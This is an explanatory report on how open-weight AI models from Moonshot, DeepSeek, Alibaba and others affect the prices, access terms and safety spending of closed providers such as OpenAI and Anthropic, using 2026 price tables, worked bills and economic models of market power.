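# Open-weight AI and competition between model providers: effects on prices, access and safety investment

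## What AI model providers sell and how they compete

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and other output in response to a request. The companies that build them offer them in two main ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, which means that customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. These companies run the models on machines that they or their partners control, and charge for each use. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and a number of other developers, most of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Competition between closed and open-weight models affects what customers pay, who can use capable AI and on what terms, how developers recover the cost of building a model, and how much they spend on making it safe.

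### Training, weights and tokens

A model starts out as a very large set of numbers with no useful values. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model's predictions fit a huge body of text and other data. The finished numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI*, a McGraw Hill article for business students, compares weights to millions or billions of adjustable dials. The largest models now have trillions. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills 1.56 terabytes of storage, according to the blog of software developer Simon Willison (2026).

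A developer pays for most of a model's training before the first sale. Running the trained model to answer requests, which is called inference, costs money with every request.

Providers measure use in tokens, the small pieces into which a model breaks text. The cloud company DigitalOcean estimates in *Inference Pricing* that a token is roughly four characters, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. Prices are in dollars per million tokens. Fireworks AI, which runs models for others, bills each request for input tokens, output tokens and cached input. Input tokens are what the customer sends. Output tokens are what the model generates, and they commonly cost three to five times as much as input tokens because the model has to produce them one after another, while it can read input in bulk. Cached input is text the provider has already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a long conversation,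 and it costs much less than fresh input.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Users of a closed model never get a copy of its weights, so the developer can raise the price, tighten a safeguard or close an account, and the customer has to accept the change or leave. Once someone has downloaded the weights of an open-weight model, the developer cannot take them back, and that person can train the model further for their own purposes.

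An open-weight model has publicly available weights, while a fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so others can study how the developer made it and repeat the work. O'Claire (2026), in *The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models*, gives Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of a fully open-source model and notes that its data stopped at the end of 2024. The models that compete for business customers are mostly open-weight, and their developers keep the training data and code private.

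Licences differ too. Alibaba released its small Qwen 3.8 27B under the Apache 2 licence and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, both of which let anyone resell the model freely. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is more restrictive. Willison reports that a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. This gives Moonshot some control over larger firms that might sell access to Kimi K3 at a lower price than its own.

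Timing also gives developers some control. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23, 2026, and released the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms, so the model was closed in practice for about two weeks. Firms decide whether to release weights model by model, and can reverse their choice with the next one. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max private in May, then opened those of Qwen 3.8 Max in July.

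### The layers of the trade

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), divides the AI industry into five segments. Chipmakers such as Nvidia supply the processors. Cloud companies put those processors into data centres and rent them out. Data owners supply training material. Model developers train the models, and application firms build products on them. A few companies dominate chips and cloud, while model development has become more crowded. In January 2024, the OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding, and in April 2026 it counted 47.

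Open weights add a further trade, that of the host, a company that runs models, often ones made by others, and sells access to them. Hosts exist because a free download is not free to run. An Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of Kimi K3 alone need six of them, and chips of this class usually come in machines of eight. DigitalOcean rents such a machine for $83.10 an hour, or about $60,000 for a month of continuous use. Few customers have enough work to fill one. A host spreads the machine over many customers and bills each by the token. (At the other end of the range, Qwen 3.8 27B runs on a good laptop.)

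Among customers, the choice of model affects application firms most directly. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and that Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Coinbase's chief executive said the cryptocurrency platform had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models.

Many firms work in several layers, and this influences their views on openness. Google trains models and runs a cloud service. Microsoft has invested heavily in closed models but also earns money when customers run open ones on its machines. Nvidia publishes the weights of its own Nemotron models and sells chips, which are in greater demand when more models are in use.

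### The main developers in late 2026

The leading closed developers are OpenAI (GPT-6), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The leading open-weight developers are all Chinese: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, MiniMax and Xiaomi. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in mid-July open-weight models from five of them held the top five places by weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through one account. The ranking overstates their share of the overall market because it covers a single marketplace whose users favor cheap models, and it counts tokens rather than dollars. Outside China, Nvidia, Meta, the French company Mistral and the American start-up Reflection AI also publish weights. OpenAI and Google sell closed flagship models but have also released smaller open-weight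 models, gpt-oss and Gemma respectively.

Providers compete on test scores, price, reliability, security and how well a model fits the customer's software. Switching models has become easy in some uses. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) writes that trying a new model on a programming project only takes flipping a toggle in the coding tool. On September 22, during a run of price cuts, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

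### One job, several bills

A company that has a model read and summarise a large archive might use about 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, or roughly 7.5 million words in and 1.5 million words out. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* gives the model's price at its launch in September 2026 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the job would cost 10 × $4 + 2 × $20 = $80.

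Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest open-weight substitute. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scored it at 55 on its general index, against 58 for Opus 5.5. DigitalOcean sells both models and charges $2 and $10 for Kimi, so the same job costs 10 × $2 + 2 × $10 = $40. The table adds other models from DigitalOcean's list of December 1, 2026, at standard rates without cached input.

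| Model | Developer | Type | Input, per million | Output, per million | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $40.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | $2.00 | $10.00 | $40.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Open-weight | $2.00 | $6.00 | $32.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | $1.40 | $4.40 | $22.80 |
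| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open-weight | $0.30 | $1.20 | $5.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2.00 |

A small closed model has the lowest bill in the table, and OpenAI's mid-range model costs exactly as much as Kimi, so open-weight models are not always cheaper. The models also differ in ability, so the bills can't be used to compare the cost of a given level of performance. Economists measure that with a quality-adjusted price, which can fall even when no seller changes its list prices.

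The simple bill is also a poor guide to the cost of coding agents, programs that work in many steps and send the whole conversation back to the model at each one. Woolf puts cached input at 96 to 99 percent of the tokens they use. Suppose an agent uses 97 million cached tokens, 2 million fresh input tokens and 1 million output tokens. DigitalOcean charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for both Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the total is $47.40 with Opus and $33.40 with Kimi, excluding a surcharge on Claude models for storing text in the cache. Kimi's price advantage falls from half to about 30 percent. The actual difference could be smaller or larger, because two models rarely use the same number of tokens to finish the same task.

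### Fixed cost, marginal cost and market power

Training is a fixed cost, the same whether the developer sells a thousand tokens or a trillion. It is also a sunk cost, because the developer can't recover the money if the model fails. Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit, which here is mainly computing. If the $83.10-an-hour machine above produced 10,000 tokens a second across all users (an illustrative figure), it would make 36 million tokens an hour, at $2.31 per million. With half the customers, the cost per token would double. Hosts therefore discount work that can fill idle hours. Fireworks AI, for example, takes 50 percent off jobs that can wait.

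A hypothetical developer spends $100 million on training a model, sells 50 trillion tokens over the model's life and pays $1 in computing for each million tokens. Training adds $2 per million tokens, so the developer needs an average price of $3 per million to break even. A host that downloaded the same weights for free could break even at little more than $1.

If two hosts offer that model at $3, either one can take the other's customers by dropping to $2.90, and the other does better by answering with $2.80 than by losing them. They keep undercutting each other until the price is near $1, where another cut would mean a loss. This is why identical products tend to sell near marginal cost. The argument works only if customers see no difference between the sellers and can switch freely, and if the hosts have enough machines to serve everyone who comes.

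Actual prices fit the theory only loosely. Fireworks AI and DigitalOcean charge the same prices as each other for fresh input and for output on GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Competition could explain this, but the two firms could equally be copying each developer's own prices. A third host, Doubleword, lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at half their price in its *Models & Pricing*. Unless Doubleword is losing money on it, the other two are charging well above the lowest cost at which a host can serve the model.

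A seller has market power if it can hold its price above marginal cost without losing most of its customers. Market power may come from a better product or from switching costs, meaning the money, time and risk of changing models. The customer's outside option, which is the best alternative to the seller's offer, limits that power. For the buyer with the $80 bill, Kimi at $40 is an outside option, so Anthropic can keep the sale only if Opus 5.5 is worth the extra $40 to that buyer.

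Some effects of a sale, called externalities, fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected damage from hacking, of which only $5 million would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost business. The developer could expect to save $5 million by leaving the safeguard out, even though including it would make society as a whole $40 million better off.

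### Safety investment

Safety investment is money, computing power or staff used to make a model less likely to cause harm, or a delay accepted for the same purpose. Testing is the most visible form. Before releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic had outside groups, including the evaluator METR, examine the model, and audited its behaviour itself in thousands of simulated scenarios (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Another form is alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, for instance by staying within limits a user has set. Security work protects the model's weights and the company's systems from theft and tampering.

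Safeguards are controls that block or redirect dangerous requests while the model is in use. They can reduce the product's quality. When safeguards on Opus 5.5 activated during benchmark tests, an older and weaker Claude model finished the task, which Anthropic says probably lowered the published scores.

An open-weight developer cannot rely on controls of this kind, because whoever runs the weights can remove them. It has to change the model itself before release. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Z.ai began selling GLM-5.4 in November but held back the weights until it had completed what it called "necessary safety hardening". This delay is a safety investment, but it also spares Z.ai competition from other hosts while the weights stay private. Similarly,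 Anthropic lists safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, with its protections against biological and cyber misuse, but they also protect its revenue.

Safety work takes computing, staff and time that developers could use for other things. A test that runs on 100 eight-chip machines for a week uses computing worth $1.4 million at DigitalOcean's rental price, which could have gone into training the next model or serving customers. Researchers who design safety tests could otherwise be improving the model's coding. Time may be the scarcest of the three. The OECD finds that a model usually stays among the best available for its price for only a few months, so an extra month of testing can take up a large part of the period in which it sells best. Developers' total spending on safety is hard to estimate. The OECD's estimates of investment in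 frontier models, for example, include alignment training in development costs.

### Price, access and safety as separate questions

Price is what a customer pays for a given level of performance. Access covers who can obtain a capable model, run it on their own machines and change it, and who can take it away from them. GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest model in the table and gives customers the least independence, because OpenAI can withdraw it at any time. A company that has the weights of Kimi K3 can keep using them whatever Moonshot later decides, but it needs a very expensive machine to run the model.

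Safety concerns how likely a model is to cause harm and who bears that harm, which low prices and wide access do not determine. A price war could reduce spending on testing, or it could push developers to win customers with more dependable models. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers look for flaws the developer missed, but it also lets attackers remove the safeguards.

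## How open weights push prices down

Open weights can lower prices in two steps. Hosts that sell the same open-weight model compete with each other, which pulls its price towards the cost of running it. Customers of closed developers then have a cheap alternative and will leave if the price gap is too large. Price lists show the first step fairly clearly. The second is harder to establish because closed developers had several other reasons to cut prices in 2026.

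### Many hosts, one model

A closed developer chooses who sells its model. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and such contracts usually keep the price the same everywhere. With an open-weight model, any company that has the hardware to run it and meets the licence terms can sell access to it.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, followed prices and use on OpenRouter. They counted 27 companies running models for customers in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, and most of the newcomers sold open-weight models. By then, 14 open-weight models had at least ten sellers each. Weighting by use, they also found that prices changed in 10.5 percent of weekly observations for open-weight models, compared with 0.9 percent for closed ones.

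To compare price levels, they regressed the logarithm of each model's input price on its score in Artificial Analysis's general index, whether its weights were open, and features such as the length of text it can handle. The coefficient on open weights was about −2. Since e⁻² is 0.135, an open-weight model cost about 87 percent less than a closed model with the same score. If the closed model cost $5 per million input tokens, the open-weight model cost about $0.68. Models with the same score aren't necessarily equally useful, so part of that gap probably reflects differences the index doesn't measure.

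Competition has not pushed every host's price down to marginal cost. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts often charged very different prices for the same open-weight model, a wider spread than they expected. Faster hosts charge more, which explains some of the difference. But they also estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10 percent sells only slightly over 10 percent more tokens. If customers simply chose the cheapest host, it would gain nearly the whole market. And 137 of the open-weight models in their data had only one host, so there was no rival host to undercut. Competition pushes prices towards serving cost most strongly for popular models, which are also the most likely to attract a closed developer's customers.

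### The ceiling on a closed price

A customer stays with a closed model as long as the deal is at least as good as switching. Write *v* for what the finished job is worth to the customer, *p* for the price, and *s* for the switching cost per job, with subscripts *c* for closed and *o* for open. The customer stays if

v_c − p_c ≥ v_o − p_o − s

and rearranging gives the highest price the closed developer can charge:

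p_c ≤ p_o + (v_c − v_o) + s

The closed price can be at most the open price, plus the value of the closed model's better quality, plus the switching cost.

The archive job from the previous section cost $80 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $40 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Suppose Opus makes fewer mistakes, which saves the customer $25 of checking per job. Moving to Kimi would take $1,500 of an engineer's time, or $15 per job if the customer expects to run the job 100 times. The most Anthropic can charge and still keep the sale is $40 + $25 + $15 = $80. If hosts cut Kimi's price to $30, this ceiling drops to $70. If Moonshot's next model also closes half the quality gap, it drops to $57.50. An open-weight model can therefore put pressure on closed prices by improving, even if its own price doesn't fall. At the original prices and quality gap, a customer who runs the job 1,000 times has a switching cost of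 only $1.50 per job, so the ceiling is $66.50.

The price can be well below this ceiling, because the customer's best alternative may be another closed model. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same $40 as Kimi for this job. Each alternative sets its own ceiling, and the lowest ceiling limits the price.

A cheaper open-weight model can lead a closed developer to raise its price if the developer sells to all its customers at one list price. Suppose 200 ordinary customers will pay up to $20 more for the closed model than for the open one, 100 demanding customers will pay up to $80 more, and each customer costs the developer $10 to serve. When the open model costs $40, the developer can charge $60 and keep everyone, earning 300 × $50 = $15,000, or charge $120 and keep only the demanding customers, earning 100 × $110 = $11,000, so it charges $60. If the open price falls to $10, the developer can keep everyone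 by charging $30, earning 300 × $20 = $6,000, or keep only the demanding customers by charging $90, earning 100 × $80 = $8,000. It therefore raises its price to $90 and loses the ordinary customers.

It earns even more by selling two models, a cheap one at $30 and a strong one at $90, which together bring in $12,000 if the demanding customers do not switch to the cheap one. Closed developers sell ranges like this (OpenAI has Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra, from cheapest to most expensive). If open weights are driving their prices down, the biggest cuts should be to the cheapest models, for which open-weight models are the closest substitutes.

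*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) provides some support for this. It fits trends to 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. Prices of the cheapest models halved about every 1.1 years and those of mid-range models about every 1.6 years, while flagship prices showed no clear downward trend. The evidence is weak because the sample is small and Du sorts models into tiers largely by price, so a flagship that becomes cheap enough stops counting as a flagship.

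### Contestability

Economists call a market contestable if a newcomer can enter, undercut the existing sellers and leave again without losing its investment. In a perfectly contestable market, even a single seller has to price as if it had rivals, because a large margin would attract one. Hosting open-weight models comes fairly close to this. A host downloads the weights for free, rents machines by the hour, and can stop renting if the business fails. Training a leading model is far from contestable, because a developer that leaves the market can't recover what it spent on training.

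Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, concedes that the theory fits model development badly but argues that the basic mechanism still works, because customers' ability to leave restrains prices. If the leading closed developers raised prices fivefold overnight, Alderson expects a huge number of people would move to open-weight models, especially for less demanding work. Alderson compares this to the drug market, where pharmaceutical companies respond to generics by cutting the price of the old drug to near the generic price and making their money on newer treatments.

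This kind of restraint can work even if hardly anyone switches. Suppose 1,000 customers would each pay at most $80 per job because an open-weight model is available, but up to $150 if it did not exist. A closed developer that charges $79 keeps them all. The open-weight model has no market share, yet each customer pays $71 less per job than the developer could otherwise charge. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens, about a quarter in December 2025, is therefore a poor measure of their effect on closed prices.

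The threat to switch to an open-weight model is credible only if customers believe the model will do the job and hosts have enough machines to serve them. A sudden rush of new customers could push up the hosts' own prices. Open-weight models also have to keep improving. Published weights stay available, but as closed models get better, the quality gap widens and closed providers can charge more. Alderson points out that Meta has kept the weights of its Muse Spark models private.

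### What the OECD measured

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. This index is the broadest measure of how far prices have fallen.

To adjust for quality, the OECD uses prices per token and test results from Artificial Analysis, and combines the test results into a single score for each model. The OECD's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum of results on undergraduate-level questions, graduate-level questions, novel problems and users' preferences. Suppose the best model scores 50 and costs $10 in the first year. In the second year, the best model scores 70 and still costs $10, but a new model scores 50 and costs $2. The price of a score of 50 has then fallen by 80 percent.

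The OECD also draws what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. A developer is on the frontier if it has a model whose quality no other model matches for less. The number of developers on the frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years. This is a better measure of competition than the total number of developers, which rose from 9 to 47, because customers can find a better or cheaper alternative to any model from a developer off the frontier, at least on the tests in the index.

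Other measures show much faster falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Both studies use the price of the cheapest model at a given level, which is what a customer who always shops around would pay. When Gundlach and colleagues include models that were never the best deal, their estimates shrink by almost half.

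The OECD says open-source development has put pressure on incumbents' prices. However, its index combines open-weight and closed models, so it cannot be used to measure how much of the fall in prices open weights caused.

### The price cuts of 2026

Until 2026, closed developers seldom cut the price of a model that was already on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in data running to November 2025. Developers usually released a better model at the old price, as Anthropic did when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This pattern held even after January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and offered access at a tenth of the usual price (André, Bétin and colleagues, *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, 2025). In Du's data, R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with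 $15 for OpenAI's o1. One quarter later, the typical price of a reasoning model in the same data was back at $10.

This doesn't fit well with a simple account in which open weights push prices down, since the number of hosts more than tripled during the same period. Customers may have valued the extra quality of closed models so much that prices for those models were still well below the level at which customers would switch to open ones. Closed developers may also have competed by improving their models at a constant price, which lowers the quality-adjusted price just as a price cut would.

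In the summer of 2026 they began cutting prices directly. The table shows the main steps and the cost of the archive job, which uses 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. Most of the prices come from Woolf, and the last row comes from OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list.

| Date | Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | $0.14 | $0.28 | $1.96 |
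| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $22.00 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $110.00 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $100.00 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $4.40 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4.00 | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $200.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
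| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $40.00 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $160.00 |

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent only three weeks after launch (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). The same day, it cut the price of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20 percent and left Sol's unchanged. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 on September 1, but cancelled the increase in a note added to *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) on August 10. OpenAI then cut Sol's price, at first as a promotion, and on September 22 released GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same day.

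In three months, OpenAI's cheapest model went from costing eleven times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash for this job to costing four cents more. OpenAI was clearly paying attention to DeepSeek. It published a chart of quality against cost per task for the July cut, and Woolf observes that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model on that chart. GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro both cost $40, but that is weaker evidence. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a month after GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI can't have copied its price.

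### Other explanations

Many commentators, including Liu (2026) in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, credit Chinese open-weight developers with the price cuts. The companies that cut prices say their models became cheaper to run.

The companies' account is partly right. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the low-level software that runs the models, which helped cut serving costs by 20 percent, and ran experiments that made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. If those gains do not overlap, they lower the cost per token by about 30 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). OpenAI also lists improvements it does not quantify, such as sending requests to idle hardware. These would have to be very large for efficiency alone to explain an 80 percent price cut. More likely, the launch price included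 a wide margin and OpenAI gave up much of it.

How much customers save when serving gets cheaper depends on competition. A monopolist facing a linear demand curve passes on only half of a fall in marginal cost, whereas under strong competition nearly all of it goes to customers. Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that they were passing their savings on, which rivals may have forced them to do.

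Better hardware matters over years but can't explain what happened in July. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year, which is about 2 percent in three weeks. Over the 27 months of the OECD's index, the same rate would lower the cost by about 55 percent. That is a big part of the total fall, but other factors would still have to cut the remaining cost by more than half.

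Gundlach and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to separate these causes. They assume that hosts already sell open-weight models at close to cost, so falling open-weight prices reflect better technology alone. Any faster fall across the whole market must then come from shrinking margins. On a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year for all models and 4.6 for open-weight ones. The ratio is 1.15, so competition lowered prices by about 13 percent a year. On a test of competition mathematics, the factors were 11.7 and 4.7, which puts the effect of competition at about 60 percent a year. After removing the effect of hardware, they find that better algorithms lowered prices by a factor of about 3 a year on both tests.

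These estimates are very uncertain. On the science test, the 90 percent confidence intervals run from 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and from 2.2 to 9.6 for open-weight ones, so the true effect of competition could be zero. The data also end before the 2026 price cuts. The wide spread in hosts' prices casts doubt on the assumption that open-weight models sell near cost. If hosts' margins were shrinking too, the method attributes some of the effect of competition to technology. Du credits software with nearly all of the fall in prices, but counts as software whatever hardware does not explain, which also includes thinner margins.

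Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure competition from every source, including the strong competition between closed developers. Nolan quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of their pricing decisions have little to do with open weights. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with cached input at 5 percent of the normal input price, and a week later OpenAI halved its own cached price to the same 5 percent. DeepSeek had charged 2 percent for V4 Flash since April without provoking a similar response. Anthropic also priced Opus 5 at half the token price of its larger model Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* attributes that price to pressure from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese competitors.

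The two kinds of rivalry are also hard to separate in earlier data. Du's statistical test finds that price trends changed in May 2024. That month, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model, at $0.14, and OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price. Du picked the date with the strongest result from many candidates, so the reported significance level (p = 0.005) makes the break look more certain than it is.

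Open weights could affect price competition even between two companies that sell closed models. A few large sellers can often keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to match a price cut. High prices are harder to sustain if customers can switch to dozens of companies hosting open-weight models.

Planned share sales are another possible motive for the price cuts. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reports that both companies needed to show Wall Street a sustainable business before going public. That need could push prices down, since investors like fast growth, or up, since they also like healthy margins. The planned sales also don't explain why OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80 percent on the same day that it left the price of its most powerful GPT-5.6 model unchanged.

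That pattern is probably the best single piece of evidence that open weights pushed prices down. The three models came from one company, with the same investors and much the same hardware, and the price cut was deepest where open-weight substitutes were strongest. But small models may have gained more from the new software, and closed rivals also sell cheap small models. Open weights very likely contributed to the price cuts on the cheapest models. For the more expensive models, competition between OpenAI and Anthropic explains the timing at least as well as open weights do.

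### What would isolate the effect

The cleanest evidence would come from cases where a model's weights become public and nothing else changes. Moonshot came close to this when it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks after launching the model. The launch gave closed developers a new competitor, and the release of the weights let many more sellers offer the same model. If closed developers' prices tend to fall after releases like this, open weights push prices down further than a new competitor alone would.

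A single case proves little, since the release of the weights was expected and closed developers do not change prices every two weeks. Researchers would need to study dozens of releases, preferably including some unexpected ones. They should also compare price changes for tasks that open-weight models do badly. If closed developers' prices fell just as much for those tasks, the cause would have to be something that affects the whole market, such as cheaper chips.

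Records of what it costs closed developers to serve each model would help even more, because they would show how much of each price cut came from lower costs and how much from lower margins. Developers don't publish these figures, but a competition authority could demand them. A rule barring some customers, such as government contractors, from using Chinese open-weight models could provide another test. If closed developers then gave those customers smaller discounts than similar firms got, the difference would be a fairly direct estimate of what the option to switch to those models is worth. It would miss any effect on list prices, because both groups face the same ones.

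### Token prices and the cost of a task

Lower token prices do not always mean lower bills. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it takes. If the price halves but the task takes five times as many tokens, the task costs two and a half times as much.

Agents are the main reason token counts have grown, because every step they take, including correcting their own mistakes, uses more tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) links this to OpenRouter's growth from 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

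Customers also keep moving to stronger models. While the cost of a *given* test score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the *best* model on the same tests was rising by a factor of 3 to 18. In their example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best available result becomes ten times as expensive. Demirer and colleagues see a similar pattern in what people pay. The average price per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly level in 2025 while the typical model in use became considerably more capable, so customers took much of the gain as better models.

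Total spending can therefore rise during a price war. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many models, showing that the average cost per token fell to 43 percent of its April 2026 level by the autumn while total spending rose. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within four months, according to *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 balancing high performance with lower costs* (2026). Developers have responded to complaints about bills by adding controls as well as cutting prices. Opus 5 has a setting for low, medium or high effort. In *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle*, Forlini (2026) connects this setting to business customers' worries about cost.

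The cost of doing a given task with AI has generally fallen. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6 percent of their cost per task. Customers with bigger bills are usually getting more work done, so a bigger bill does not show that AI has become worse value.

The price ceiling also depends on the cost of a finished task. Suppose an open-weight model costs $2 per million tokens and needs 3 million tokens for a job, while a closed model costs $4 per million and needs 1.5 million. The job costs $6 with either model. The open-weight model's price per token is half as high, but it puts no more pressure on the closed developer than any other rival that does the job for $6. Comparisons per token, including the 87 percent gap that Demirer and colleagues measured, overstate the pressure from open weights when the cheaper model needs more tokens to finish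 a task.

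## Why many customers still pay more for closed models

Kimi K3 illustrates the gap between token prices and the cost of finished work. At its launch in July 2026, K3's output tokens cost $15 per million, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's $30. But K3 used about twice as many output tokens as the typical model on Artificial Analysis's tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that running the full set cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with Sol, a saving of 29 percent. K3 also produced text at less than half Sol's speed.

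In the summer of 2025, open-weight models on OpenRouter cost between a sixth and an eighth as much per token as closed ones, yet customers sent four-fifths of their tokens to closed models. This is harder to explain than a customer turning down a modest discount on a slower model.

### What the higher price buys

A cheap model may do as well as an expensive one on an easy task, such as sorting emails, but small differences in accuracy build up on long tasks. If an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row, a closed model that succeeds at each step 99.5 percent of the time finishes 77.8 percent of its jobs (0.995⁵⁰), while an open-weight model that succeeds 99 percent of the time finishes only 60.5 percent. If a job costs $4 with the closed model and $1 with the open one, the closed model is the better deal whenever a failed job costs the customer more than about $17 ($3 ÷ 0.173), or about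 ten minutes' work for an engineer who costs $100 an hour. The gap may be smaller in practice because agents can sometimes correct their own mistakes.

Switching costs also raise the price a closed developer can charge. Companies write prompts and tests to suit one model's behavior, give a coding agent permissions, and connect it to their other software. They have to redo much of this work for a new model, and the amount grows the longer they use the old one.

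Customers also pay for reliable service. Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions. Customers can get around such shortages by buying from another host, but hosts vary a lot in how quickly they respond. Demirer and colleagues found that in about 14 percent of cases, a host took more than five times as long to start answering as the fastest host of the same open-weight model.

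Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier that documents how it handles data, submits to audits and accepts liability for failures. Downloaded weights come with none of this. A company that hosts an open-weight model can offer some of it by contract, but may be reluctant to take responsibility for the behaviour of a model it didn't train.

Some of the reluctance to use open-weight models comes from misunderstandings about data security. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, report that some organisations they met believed using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors, or that a foreign developer could intercept their queries even if they ran the model on their own machines.

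### The puzzle of 2025

Nagle and Yue recorded daily token use and prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They used the lowest nonzero price when several hosts sold the same model. They then matched the models to results on four tests, which covered graduate-level science, general knowledge, competitive programming and people's preferences between two anonymous answers.

Open-weight models handled 20.7 percent of tokens on average but brought in only 4.2 percent of revenue. In one week in September, Anthropic took in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the highest-earning open-weight developer, took in $76,000. Yet the open-weight models in use averaged 89.6 percent of the closed models' score on the science test. The average time for an open-weight model to match the best closed score on that test also fell, from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year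 later.

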